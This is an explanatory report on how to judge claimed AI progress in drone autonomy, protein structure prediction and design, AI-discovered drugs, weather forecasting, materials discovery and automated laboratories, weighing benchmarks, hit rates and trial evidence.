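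Inspection is easier for drones than delivery because a drone that checks a power station or a railway yard can fly the same route from the same charging dock every day. One remote pilot can supervise several of these drones at once. The most useful figures are the share of flights completed without the pilot taking over and the number of drones per pilot, but makers rarely include either when they report flight totals.

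### Autonomy in military drones

A military drone can be autonomous in several ways. It may navigate without a satellite signal or a radio link. It may keep following a target that a person has selected, which helps when jamming cuts the video link in the last seconds of flight. Or it may choose a target by itself. Makers often use "autonomous" for all of these, but successful navigation is not evidence that a drone can tell a soldier from a civilian.

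Analysts have the most evidence about the first two. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, Kateryna Bondar examined Ukraine's use of AI in drones. She reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The estimate is plausible, since jamming defeats many manually steered drones, but it doesn't come from a controlled trial. The success rate would also depend on the weather, the type of target and the strength of the jamming. Bondar wrote that people still made the decisions to attack.

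Claims that a drone chose its own target are much harder to check. In 2021, a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, that could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel described what the drone was programmed to do, but didn't establish that it had selected a person by itself or that anyone had died in such an attack. News outlets nevertheless presented the incident as possibly the first autonomous killing.

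Physical evidence rarely shows whether a drone selected its own target. Wreckage can show that it carried a camera and a processor powerful enough to recognise objects, but not which mode the operator had switched on. A video of a strike looks the same whether a person or a program picked the target. Forecasters therefore need software logs, official testimony or an inspection to check a prediction about target selection, whereas they can use field trials and loss rates to check one about navigation under jamming.

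## Measuring progress in protein, genome and drug design

Predicting the shapes of proteins is the one AI task in biology with a public record as good as the crash data for self-driving cars. The record for designing new proteins is patchier, and few AI-designed medicines have finished large trials. Journalists often fail to distinguish these tasks, partly because the same companies work on all of them.

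Structure prediction works out a molecule's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Design proposes a new molecule for a particular job, such as attaching to a protein on a cancer cell. A medicine also has to reach the right part of the body, cause no serious harm and improve patients' health, which only trials in people can establish. Progress in prediction can come well before progress in medicines, as it has at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. In February 2026, the company claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of how small molecules sit inside proteins. By November it had raised at least $7.7 billion without testing a drug in people or announcing which drugs it was developing, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*.

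### How a structure predictor works

AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, predicts a protein's shape in four steps:

1. It searches databases for related proteins from other species and lines up their sequences.
2. A neural network picks out positions that tend to change together. If a mutation at one position usually comes with a mutation at another, the two probably touch in the folded protein.
3. The network combines these clues with patterns from the known structures in its training data, and outputs a position for each atom.
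4. It estimates its own error for each part of the protein, so users know which parts to trust.

AlphaFold 2 needs both known structures and paired mutations, and for some molecules one of these is scarce. The known structures come from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of shapes that laboratories have measured. Antibodies have few paired mutations because each one develops inside a single person or animal rather than evolving alongside its target for millions of years. RNA has few known structures. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that the PDB released only 116 structures of RNA alone in 2024. Coding agents built on language models depend on the same archives, and *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) found that their accuracy drops sharply without them.

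### What the CASP contests measure

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has run every two years since 1994. Laboratories tell the organisers about unpublished protein structures that they have measured or will soon measure. The organisers release the sequences, teams submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare these with the measurements. Teams can't have trained on the unpublished structures, though they may have trained on those of closely related proteins.

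The main score for single proteins is GDT_TS, which *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines as the average of four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom lies within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of its measured position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. For example, a prediction scores 83.75 if it places 60% of these atoms within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8. Predictions that score above about 90 are comparable in accuracy to laboratory measurements.

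*AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes gradual progress in predicting the structures of moderately hard proteins from the mid-1990s to 2016, while difficult ones remained out of reach. In DeepMind's chart of the hardest category, the winner's median score was around 40 or lower until 2016. The first AlphaFold raised it to just under 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. Across all targets, AlphaFold 2 had a median of 92.4, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*.

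AlphaFold 2's lead was largest on the hardest targets, where older methods had the least to copy from. *Protein Structure Prediction* compares teams by TM-score, another measure of similarity, which runs from 0 to 1. On easy targets with known relatives, AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.95 and David Baker's team at the University of Washington averaged 0.84. On the hardest targets, they averaged 0.84 and 0.61 respectively.

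Extrapolating the trend in 2016 would have underestimated progress by 2020, while extrapolating the gains of those four years would have overestimated later progress, because the score has a ceiling. Scores for single proteins rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, even though AlphaFold 3 came out in between. Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who include CASP's organisers, think that most predictions are now as close to the measurements as experimental error allows. The remaining gains come from reducing the number of bad predictions.

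Predictions of protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, improved one round later. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least one team produced a successful model for 31% of complexes in 2020 and 90% in 2022. A model was successful if it scored above 0.5 on four measures of similarity, a threshold well short of experimental accuracy. In 2024, the leading teams predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy. That was a moderate improvement on 2022, and some of it may have come from easier targets.

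The table lists the main weaknesses in 2024, from the account by Kryshtafovych and colleagues.

| Task | Result in 2024 | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large single proteins | 18 of the 21 targets with a best score below 90 had at least 500 amino acids | More parts to place correctly |
| Antibodies attached to their targets | Poor scores on 3 of 8, even for the best team | No shared evolutionary history |
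| RNA with no known relative | Almost all predictions poor, and deep learning no better than older methods | Few known structures |
| Small molecules inside proteins | About half of AlphaFold 3's predictions accurate enough for a chemist | Few measured examples of new kinds of molecule |
| Proteins with several shapes | High accuracy on a previously unknown shape for 1 of 10 | Most archive entries show a single shape |

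The team with the best result on antibodies combined extensive sampling with an older docking method, which tries many ways of fitting two molecules together. The team's success rate was above 60%, but with only eight targets, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

The most telling result for drug design comes from CASP, which asked teams to rank small molecules by how tightly they bind to a protein. It scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The best τ was 0.42, so about 71% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Teams did no better after they received the measured structures, so even a perfect structure predictor would leave much of a drug designer's problem unsolved.

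CASP (2026) called the 2024 results a plateau and designed the 2026 round, CASP17, around the unsolved problems, with a separate category for antibodies and other immune complexes. The conference began in Rome on November 30. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's program runs several prediction models and selects the best of their answers. These are rankings without accuracy scores, so they don't show whether the plateau has ended. Average scores could also fall while the methods improve, because CASP17 deliberately collected difficult targets.

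### How a design model works

The best-known design model is RFdiffusion, from Baker's laboratory. The laboratory took known protein structures, moved their parts to random positions in small steps, and trained a network to undo each step. To design a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target, the network starts with random positions next to the target and repeatedly refines them into a plausible backbone. Another network proposes amino acids that should fold into that backbone. Designers then use a structure predictor to check whether the sequence would fold and attach as planned, and test only the best candidates experimentally.

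Predicting protein structures and designing proteins have enough in common that ByteDance built its design model by converting a structure predictor into a generator, as *SeedProteo* (2025) explains. Complexa, introduced in *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026), can use more computing on each design to search through more candidates before anyone makes one. It also lets users request particular folds, because earlier generators mostly produced simple spirals called alpha helices.

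The training data limit design models in two ways. The archive they share with structure predictors has many examples of proteins that bind but almost none of pairs that don't. And the structure predictor that filters the designs is weakest on antibodies, which are among the most valuable products. *ProtDBench* (2026) tests the filter by checking two structure predictors' selections against laboratory results for RFdiffusion designs on six targets. Such checks matter because many papers report a design as a "success" if it passes a structure predictor's filter, and the hit rate in the laboratory can be much lower.

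### Hit rates since 2022

The table begins with results from Cao and colleagues (2022), who used Rosetta, a mainly physics-based design program. Watson and colleagues (2023) introduced RFdiffusion. Chai Discovery, a San Francisco start-up, announced Chai-2 in 2025, and Stark and colleagues at MIT presented BoltzGen later that year. All these figures come from the developers themselves. A nanobody is a small antibody of the kind found in llamas.

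| System | What it designed | Designs tested per target | Result | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosetta, 2022 | Small binders for 12 proteins | 15,000 to 100,000 | Under 1% | Binding in a mass screen |
| RFdiffusion, 2023 | Small binders for 5 proteins | 95 | 19% | At least half the signal of a known binder |
| Chai-2, 2025 | Small binders for 5 proteins | About 20 | 68% | Measurable binding |
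| Chai-2, 2025 | Antibodies and nanobodies for 52 proteins | Up to 20 | 16% | Measurable binding |
| BoltzGen, 2025 | Small binders and nanobodies for 9 unfamiliar proteins | Up to 15 of each | A hit for 6 of the 9 proteins | Strong (nanomolar) binding |

For small binders, the hit rate rose from under 1% to about 70% in three years. SeedProteo's developers report 70% to 80% on two therapeutic targets. A laboratory that once had to screen tens of thousands of designs can now expect several hits from a few dozen, at least on favourable targets. But the rate can't rise much further, so like the CASP score for single proteins, it will soon be of little use for measuring progress.

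The definition of success matters as much as the rate. Chemists measure binding strength by the dissociation constant K, which is the concentration at which a binder occupies half of its targets. At concentration c, the occupied share is

c / (c + K)

A binder with a dissociation constant of 1 micromolar occupies 91% of its targets at a concentration of 10 micromolar, roughly that used in RFdiffusion's original test. At 10 nanomolar, a thousandth of that concentration, it occupies only 1%. A binder could therefore count as a hit in a test at the higher concentration and still be useless as a drug.

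Binding strength has improved too. *SeedProteo* reports K values in the picomolar range, which means binding about a million times stronger than in that example. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the Washington security organisation NTI, reports that RFdiffusion binders are comparable in strength to therapeutic antibodies. The experts it consulted still described the period as one of refinement rather than fundamental change.

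### Do the hit rates hold on new targets?

Some target proteins are much easier to design for than others. When Google DeepMind tested its design model AlphaProteo in 2024, hit rates ranged from 9% to 88% on seven proteins, and no designs succeeded against an eighth, TNF-alpha, which is involved in arthritis. Developers also return to the same few proteins. PD-L1, which helps tumours hide from the immune system, was a target for RFdiffusion, AlphaProteo and Chai-2, and is one of the two targets in *ProteoCraft* (2026).

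Chai-2's success at designing antibodies varied widely across a broad set of targets. If every design had an independent 16% chance of working, 20 designs would produce at least one hit 97% of the time, but Chai Discovery found a hit for only half of its 52 targets. Some proteins must have been easy for the model and others close to impossible. For a buyer interested in one particular protein, the 50% success rate per target is therefore more useful than the 16% success rate per design.

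A model can also do well on a test because its training data contained something similar. The best safeguard so far is to test it on unfamiliar targets. None of the 52 proteins in Chai-2's antibody test had a known antibody in the PDB, and the nine in BoltzGen's test had little resemblance to any protein with a known binding partner. Success on these is good evidence that the models have learned something general about binding. Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* still lists the inability to extrapolate beyond training data as a main constraint on biological AI. Generalization may become harder to verify if models train on the many unpublished structures that drug companies hold, because outsiders couldn't check whether the test targets resemble them. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that the open-source project OpenFold is negotiating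 to train on private data from the drug companies that fund it, which get early access to its models.

Unpublished failures are the most serious problem. A developer can report only the targets that went well, much as Nvidia chose robot tasks that GR00T 2 had already proved able to learn. A reported success rate can also exclude designs that failed before the binding test. ProteoCraft's developers report that four of nine nanobodies (44%) bound to IFNAR2, a receptor in the immune system, but the nine include only candidates that cells could produce in sufficient amounts. If the team had ordered 20 designs, the rate per design ordered would have been 20%, which is the more relevant figure for a designer who pays for all 20.

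In open contests, the organisers test the entries themselves, so the number of designs behind a success rate is known. In 2024, the Swiss company Adaptyv Bio ran two rounds in which anyone could design a binder for EGFR, a familiar cancer target. In the first round 5 of about 200 designs bound, and in the second 53 of 400, or 13%. These rates are lower than most developers report, but entrants' skill varied widely, so the gap doesn't prove that developers exaggerate. The winning design in the second round was adapted from an existing antibody, which is easier than designing a binder from scratch.

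A larger contest, AIntibody, tested 511 antibodies from 29 organisations under identical conditions. Aureka (2026), a company that won one of the contest's three challenges, says its best antibody bound about 2,000 times more tightly than the one it started from. The target was the part of the coronavirus spike that attaches to human cells, one of the most studied proteins in the world. Aureka argues that the test was demanding because every entrant had plenty of data, so only a model that had learned the rules of binding could stand out. This is a fair defence of the ranking, but it doesn't show how well the models would do on unfamiliar targets, particularly as teams in that challenge also received laboratory data on the starting antibody.

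### Genomes

Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model from the Arc Institute in California, learns from DNA by predicting the next letter, much as a language model learns from text. Its developers showed that it can often tell harmful mutations from harmless ones, including in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer.

Generating a working genome is much harder than scoring a mutation. In 2025, researchers at Arc and Stanford used Evo models to propose about 300 genomes for a small virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of them (about 5%) worked. These were the first complete working genomes designed by AI. The designs followed a natural template of about 5,400 letters, whereas a typical bacterial genome has millions, and a virus relies on its host for most of its machinery. The 5% success rate therefore can't support a forecast for designed cells, and one result on one template doesn't establish a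 trend.

Broad models also have drawbacks. NTI reports that biological foundation models, which are large models trained for many purposes, still perform poorly in new tests on cases that differ a lot from their training data. Purpose-built tools continue to beat them on specific tasks.

### Computing power, data and safeguards

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* is the broadest survey of the field, a February 2026 database of 1,196 models released since September 2024. Nearly half design proteins or small molecules. Language models extracted most of the entries from papers, and people reviewed the 72 most notable ones, so small percentages are approximate.

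Reported training compute for these models ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 operations. A run at the top of that range costs millions of dollars but uses about a hundredth of the compute of a frontier language model's training run. Epoch AI gives no growth rate for these models, but its earlier dataset, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, showed a large increase in compute from 2017 to 2021 and slower growth afterwards.

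That slowdown may not matter much, because Epoch AI judges that data availability and quality limit biological models more than compute does. If so, the number of new measurements is a better leading indicator of progress. OpenBind, a British project, aims to measure 500,000 structures of proteins with small molecules attached within five years, which should help most with predicting how drugs fit their targets. Nothing on that scale is planned for RNA, where each new structure is still expensive. A forecaster could reasonably expect faster progress on small-molecule drugs than on RNA, even if both fields have the same compute.

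Only 3.2% of the models in the database have any documented safeguard against misuse, such as restricting access or leaving dangerous sequences out of the training data. The share is 95% among frontier language models and 1.4% among all other models. Developers documented a pre-release risk assessment for 2.5% of models. Evo 2 is one of the exceptions, since its developers assessed its risks and excluded some viral sequences from training.

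These figures cover only the safeguards that developers documented, and Epoch AI didn't assess whether they work. Many of the models may also pose too little risk to need any. But about 23% have open weights, so anyone can download and modify them, and developers can't easily add safeguards after that. About one model in five is adapted from an earlier one, most often ESM-2, so the decisions of a few developers affect many later models.

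### AI-designed drugs in trials

Drug trials have three main phases. Phase I checks safety and dose in a small group, Phase II looks for a first sign of benefit in patients, and Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or existing treatment in a large group. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase I were successful, as were four of the ten that had completed Phase II.

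The Phase I rate of 88% is well above the industry's 52% for 2011 to 2020, as measured by the trade group BIO. The sample is only 24 molecules, but the 95% interval of 68% to 97% excludes the industry rate, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The Phase II rate of 40% has an interval of 12% to 74%, which includes the industry's 29%, so that difference could easily be chance.

The effect on approvals depends on what happens to the extra drugs that get through Phase I. The first row below uses BIO's industry averages.

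| Scenario | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III | Regulator approves | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry average | 52% | 29% | 58% | 91% | 7.9% |
| Phase I improves, later rates stay the same | 88% | 29% | 58% | 91% | 13% |
| Phase I improves, but the extra drugs all fail in Phase II | 88% | 17% | 58% | 91% | 7.9% |

The outcome in the last row is quite possible. A design model can produce a molecule that is well absorbed and has few side effects, which should do well in Phase I. But the molecule will still fail to help patients in Phase II if it acts on a protein that has little to do with the disease. Companies may also have started with well-understood proteins, which would raise the Phase I success rate regardless of what their software contributed. Better molecules will lead to many more medicines only if companies also get better at choosing what the molecules should act on.

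Randomised trials provide the best evidence on individual drugs, and their results are mixed:

| Drug and developer | What AI contributed | Randomised trial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine | Choice of target and design of the molecule | Phase II, 71 patients with a lung-scarring disease | Lung capacity rose at the highest dose and fell on placebo |
| Zasocitinib, Takeda | Computer screening of candidates, mostly by physics simulation | Two Phase III trials in psoriasis | Both met their main goals, Takeda said in December 2025 |
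| REC-994, Recursion | A new use for a known compound | Phase II, 62 patients with malformed blood vessels in the brain | Safe, but longer follow-up didn't confirm early signs of benefit; dropped in 2025 |
| BEN-2293, BenevolentAI | Choice of target | Phase II in eczema | No better than placebo for itch or inflammation |

Rentosertib is the clearest test of AI drug design, because software helped identify its target and design the molecule. After 12 weeks, lung capacity had risen by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fallen by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo. Based on a rough calculation from the published intervals, the difference is 119 millilitres, with a 95% interval from about −11 to 248. The trial mainly tested safety and was too small to settle whether the drug works, but the results justify a larger trial.

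Zasocitinib has much stronger evidence of benefit, but it is less clearly an AI drug. The biotech company Nimbus found it with Schrödinger software that mainly simulates the physics of binding, with machine learning in support. The protein it blocks, TYK2, was already a proven target, since an earlier psoriasis drug acts on it. A forecast of when regulators will first approve an AI-designed medicine has to specify whether zasocitinib counts, because that choice could move the date by several years.

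## Measuring progress in materials discovery, weather prediction and automated laboratories

Researchers in weather prediction and materials discovery both report large gains from AI, but only weather forecasters can check those gains against a continuous operating record. They can score a ten-day forecast ten days after they issue it. Chemists have never tried to make most of the crystals that AI models predict, so the error rate of those predictions is largely unknown.

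### How a learned weather model works

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has long run a physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. In 2025 it added a learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). A version that makes a single forecast started in February. An ensemble version, which makes 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather, followed on July 1.

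AIFS makes a forecast in three steps:

1. It starts from an analysis, which is ECMWF's best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. This consists of temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities at many heights, on a grid with points about 31 km apart.
2. A neural network that passes information between nearby grid points turns this state into a prediction of the state six hours later.
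3. The prediction becomes the input for the next six hours. A ten-day forecast takes 40 such rounds.

The network learned how weather develops mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather, and contains no equations of motion. ECMWF trained version 2 of the ensemble on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2022, then fine-tuned it on the centre's own more recent analyses. According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, a forecast takes less than a minute on a single graphics processor.

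### How meteorologists score forecasts

For an ensemble, the usual score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If y is the observed value and the x's are the ensemble's forecasts, then

CRPS = average of |xᵢ − y| − ½ · average of |xᵢ − xⱼ|

and lower is better. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 10 degrees. Two forecasts of 8 and 12 degrees have an average error of 2 and score 1. Two forecasts of 12 degrees also have an average error of 2, but they score 2, because they gave no hint of uncertainty.

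A weather forecast's score depends partly on what it is compared with. Meteorologists can use measurements from weather stations, balloons and satellites, or a later analysis, which is an estimate of the state of the atmosphere that covers the whole globe but comes partly from a physics-based model. In the first days of a forecast, ECMWF's AI ensemble (AIFS) can look worse than its physics-based ensemble (IFS) when ECMWF scores both against IFS analyses. The disadvantage disappears when ECMWF scores them against station and balloon measurements, probably because the IFS shares some errors with its own analyses.

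A good CRPS is also slightly weaker evidence for the AIFS ensemble than for the IFS ensemble. *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026) explains that developers trained the AIFS ensemble to minimise a close variant of this score, whereas the IFS comes from physical equations. A model can also become more realistic without scoring better. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the 2026 version represents the rising and sinking of tropical air much more realistically, but that this didn't directly improve its scores.

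### What the operational record shows

The table compares AIFS with the IFS. Most of the results come from Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025*, and the wave result comes from Clare and colleagues.

| Quantity | AIFS compared with the physics model |
|---|---|
| Most weather variables, several days ahead | Errors typically 5–15% lower |
| Rain and snow | About 10% better |
| Wave height (version 2) | Errors about 10% lower |
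| Position of tropical cyclones | Substantially smaller errors |
| Intensity of tropical cyclones | Generally larger errors, because forecast storms are too weak |

*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) puts the model's advantage over the physics-based IFS at 12 to 24 hours, so a six-day AIFS forecast is about as good as an IFS forecast of five to five and a half days. By a common rule of thumb, physics-based forecasts gained about one day per decade, so the new method delivered five to ten years of ordinary progress in one step.

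Extrapolating that step as a new rate of progress would be a mistake. In October 2025, ECMWF's technical advisory committee noted that AIFS performed about as well as several other learned models and that skill had fallen slightly over the previous 12 months. The decline may mean little, since the weather is harder to predict in some years than in others. ECMWF corrects for this in its long-term record of the IFS by comparing the model's forecasts with forecasts from ERA5, an unchanging reference. The physics model is improving too. Its November 2024 upgrade raised ensemble scores for the upper atmosphere more than any other single upgrade since 2011.

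A model with low average error can still perform poorly in dangerous weather. AIFS makes fewer large temperature errors, especially in calm winter conditions. For tropical cyclones, it is better at predicting a storm's path (track) but worse at predicting its strength (intensity). A likely reason is its 31 km grid, which is too coarse to capture the strongest winds near a storm's centre, whereas the physics-based ensemble runs at 9 km. A forecast that "AI will beat physics at predicting hurricanes" therefore needs to specify track or intensity.

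Rare events are also harder to learn because the archive contains few of them. An event that hits a given place once a century has about a 64% chance of not appearing there in 44 years of data. AIFS can learn from similar events elsewhere, but a record-breaking event may have no close match anywhere in the archive.

AIFS needs the physics model, the IFS, for its training data and for the analysis that each forecast starts from. In 2026, an IFS upgrade changed the analyses, and AIFS version 1's temperature errors grew by up to 20% when it started from the new ones, which is more than its usual lead over the IFS. ECMWF fixed nearly all of this by fine-tuning version 2 on about half a year of the new data. A small loss remained in the Arctic, although ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that even there AIFS generally predicted surface temperature better than the IFS when scored against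 observations. To replace physics-based forecasting, AI systems would need another source of analyses.

### What a predicted crystal has to survive

An AI model can propose a new crystal in seconds, but the crystal is useful only if it is stable, can be made, has the intended property and can be manufactured at a reasonable cost. Most published counts cover the first condition, stability.

A crystal is stable if no mixture of other substances with the same overall composition has lower energy. Researchers calculate the energies with density functional theory (DFT), a standard approximation in quantum physics. The lowest-energy substances and mixtures form a boundary called the convex hull, and the key figure is

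energy of the crystal − lowest energy of any competing mixture

per atom. A negative value means that the crystal should be stable. Suppose a crystal has an energy of −0.50 electronvolts per atom and the best competing mixture has −0.45. The difference is −0.05, so the crystal lies below the hull of its competitors. If someone later finds a better competitor at −0.52, the difference becomes +0.02 and the crystal drops off the list of stable materials, although nobody has learned anything new about the crystal itself.

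*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* introduced GNoME, Google DeepMind's model for predicting crystals. It reports that GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in the Materials Project, a public database. When the new structures were also compared with one another, 381,000 (17%) still counted as stable. The paper acknowledges that future discoveries could displace these too.

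GNoME's developers described this as increasing the number of known stable crystals almost tenfold. But these are calculated predictions, and *From prediction to realization* reports that laboratories had made only several hundred AI-predicted structures by the time it was published. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions and found little evidence that they were at once new, credible and useful. Most of the predictions may still be correct. Nobody has tried to make the great majority of the structures, so the few hundred successes can't be used to calculate a success rate.

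### What A-Lab made in 17 days

A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Berkeley, tried to speed up the synthesis of predicted materials. In 2023 its team reported making 41 new materials from 58 predicted targets in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project, and the team cross-checked them against Google DeepMind's data.

A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. X-rays passing through a powder produce a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged, and software searches for a crystal structure that would produce the same pattern. A good match doesn't prove that the structure is correct, because different structures can have nearly identical patterns.

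The most common difficulty is disorder. DFT databases contain crystals in which each element has its own fixed positions, but in a real crystal two elements may share the same positions at random. About half of the crystals in the main experimental database have some disorder of this kind. A program that handles only ordered structures may mistake a known disordered material for a new ordered one.

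Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined A-Lab's data and judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials. They argued that none of A-Lab's products was new, though they praised the laboratory for completing the full cycle of synthesis and analysis without people. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* supports part of this criticism. Its automated search took seconds to find close structural matches in the experimental database for all 43 products, including two made with human help. A close match doesn't prove that two materials are the same, but the search would have provided a quick warning.

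In *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one material that had mistakenly been included in the training data and reanalysed the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. The corrected count is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%.

A-Lab's count of successes still includes partly disordered versions of a target, which Leeman and colleagues would treat as different materials. The corrected result is good evidence that robots can make many chosen compounds, but it doesn't support a forecast of how quickly they will discover new ones.

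### MatterGen's test in the laboratory

GNoME searches for stable crystals, which researchers must then search for useful ones. MatterGen, a Microsoft model, starts from the desired property. It works like the protein design model RFdiffusion, but it refines a crystal's elements, their positions and the shape of the repeating unit. Developers can fine-tune it to aim for a given stiffness or magnetism.

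The share of the model's crystals that count as stable depends on the definition. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 75% were within 0.1 electronvolts per atom of the convex hull, the paper's threshold for stability, but only 3% were below the hull. Better evidence that the model has learned real chemistry is that it reproduced more than 2,000 experimentally verified crystals that were not in its training data.

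Zeni and colleagues then looked for materials with four chosen levels of stiffness:

| Step | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Generated by MatterGen | 32,768 |
| Passed computer checks for novelty, stability and oxygen content | 75 |
| Chosen by experts for synthesis | 4 |
| Made in the laboratory, in disordered form | 1 |
| Measured within 20% of the target stiffness | 1 |

The target for the surviving material, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, was 200 gigapascals. Four measurements averaged 158, which is 21% too low. The "within 20%" result relies on the highest of the four, 169. Zeni and colleagues prefer that figure because the powder sample probably contained gaps that made it seem softer. Their choice is reasonable, but one sample isn't enough to tell how often MatterGen meets its targets.

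Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, disputes that the material was new. Scientists had described a very similar disordered oxide in 1971, and MatterGen's data already included it. Juelsholt found that the known structure fit the published diffraction pattern better than the original analysis did, and that the sample's ratio of tantalum to chromium lay between those of the predicted and known materials. At most, MatterGen had suggested a new ratio of the two metals within a known family of oxides. Juelsholt found few other known materials among MatterGen's published candidates, so the problem may not be typical. Still, the only laboratory success in the table no longer counts as evidence of discovery.

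### Stronger tests of predicted materials

*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, November 2026) describes a more informative test. The team, at the University of Florida, tried to make 34 compounds that three large databases listed as stable or nearly stable. They melted the elements together with an electric arc, examined the products by X-ray diffraction and reported every failure.

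Eight of the 34 compounds formed, though two had a different arrangement of atoms from the most stable one predicted. Only three of the 34 (9%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 24%) were new compounds in the strict sense. Ten others formed disordered versions, and eleven separated into several substances. The remaining five formed another kind of mixture or something that the team couldn't identify. The team chose arc melting because it is cheap and quick, so some of the compounds that failed to form might still form by another method. The test measures the reliability of the databases, which AI has helped to expand, rather than the reliability of one AI model.

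Di Gianluca and colleagues also collected earlier tests, and the success rates vary enormously:

| Targets | Attempted | Formed | Formed and new to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| One well-understood chemical family | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Sulfides and selenides | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| A-Lab, corrected count | 57 | 36, some disordered | None, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| Database targets tested by Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | 1 |
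| Database targets tested in Florida | 34 | 8 | 3 |

The 15 successes in the first row came from a family of compounds with 18 outer electrons per formula unit, about which chemists already had good intuition. The purest products were also predicted to be stable by about five times the typical margin of Florida's successes. The small margins elsewhere are a problem because the calculations aren't that precise. Of the 31 Florida targets that appear in more than one database, 14 are stable according to one database and unstable according to another.

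A simple filter might help predict which targets will form. It selects those that have a low predicted risk of disorder, lie below the hull in one of the databases and pass a calculation of whether vibrations would distort the structure. Eleven of the 34 targets met all three criteria. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. But the team identified the filter from the same results, and one of the successes lay almost exactly at the cut-off for disorder, so the 73% success rate will probably be lower on new targets. Testing the filter on a few hundred compounds, with the criteria fixed in advance, would be far more useful to a forecaster than another million predictions.

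None of these tests produced a usable product, and most stopped once the researchers had identified the crystal. Materials discovery therefore has nothing yet comparable to the high hit rates for small protein binders, let alone to clinical trials of drugs.

### The loop in an automated laboratory

An automated laboratory repeats four steps:

1. **Propose.** Software chooses the next recipe. A common method is Bayesian optimisation, which estimates the result of every untried recipe and how uncertain each estimate is, then picks one that is promising or informative.
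2. **Make.** Robots mix, heat or otherwise process the ingredients.
3. **Measure.** Instruments test the product.
4. **Update.** The software adds the result to its data and revises its estimates.

*Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) describes how A-Lab uses models trained on published papers to propose the first recipes, and software to suggest better ones after failures. Other laboratories start with a chosen material and search for the best version of it. The Rainbow laboratory used four robotic modules to carry out 3,648 syntheses of light-emitting nanocrystals, tuned the nanocrystals to six target colours and then scaled up production 30-fold. This throughput is impressive, but showing a speed-up would require comparing it with another way of doing the same work.

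### How the baseline changes the speed-up

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, define the acceleration factor as

number of experiments the baseline needs / number the automated method needs

to reach the same result. Random choice makes a convenient baseline because its performance is easy to calculate. To have a 50% chance of finding a recipe in the best 1%, a laboratory that picks at random needs ln(0.5) / ln(0.99), or about 69 experiments. With an acceleration factor of 6, it would need about 12.

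Six is the median in their review, but the individual factors range from 1.3 to 100. Sorting the 33 results by baseline accounts for some of the variation:

| Baseline | Results | Median factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes picked at random | 19 | 5 | 2–100 |
| Recipes spread evenly over the options | 6 | 35 | 2.5–61 |
| Another algorithm | 6 | 6.5 | 1.4–20 |
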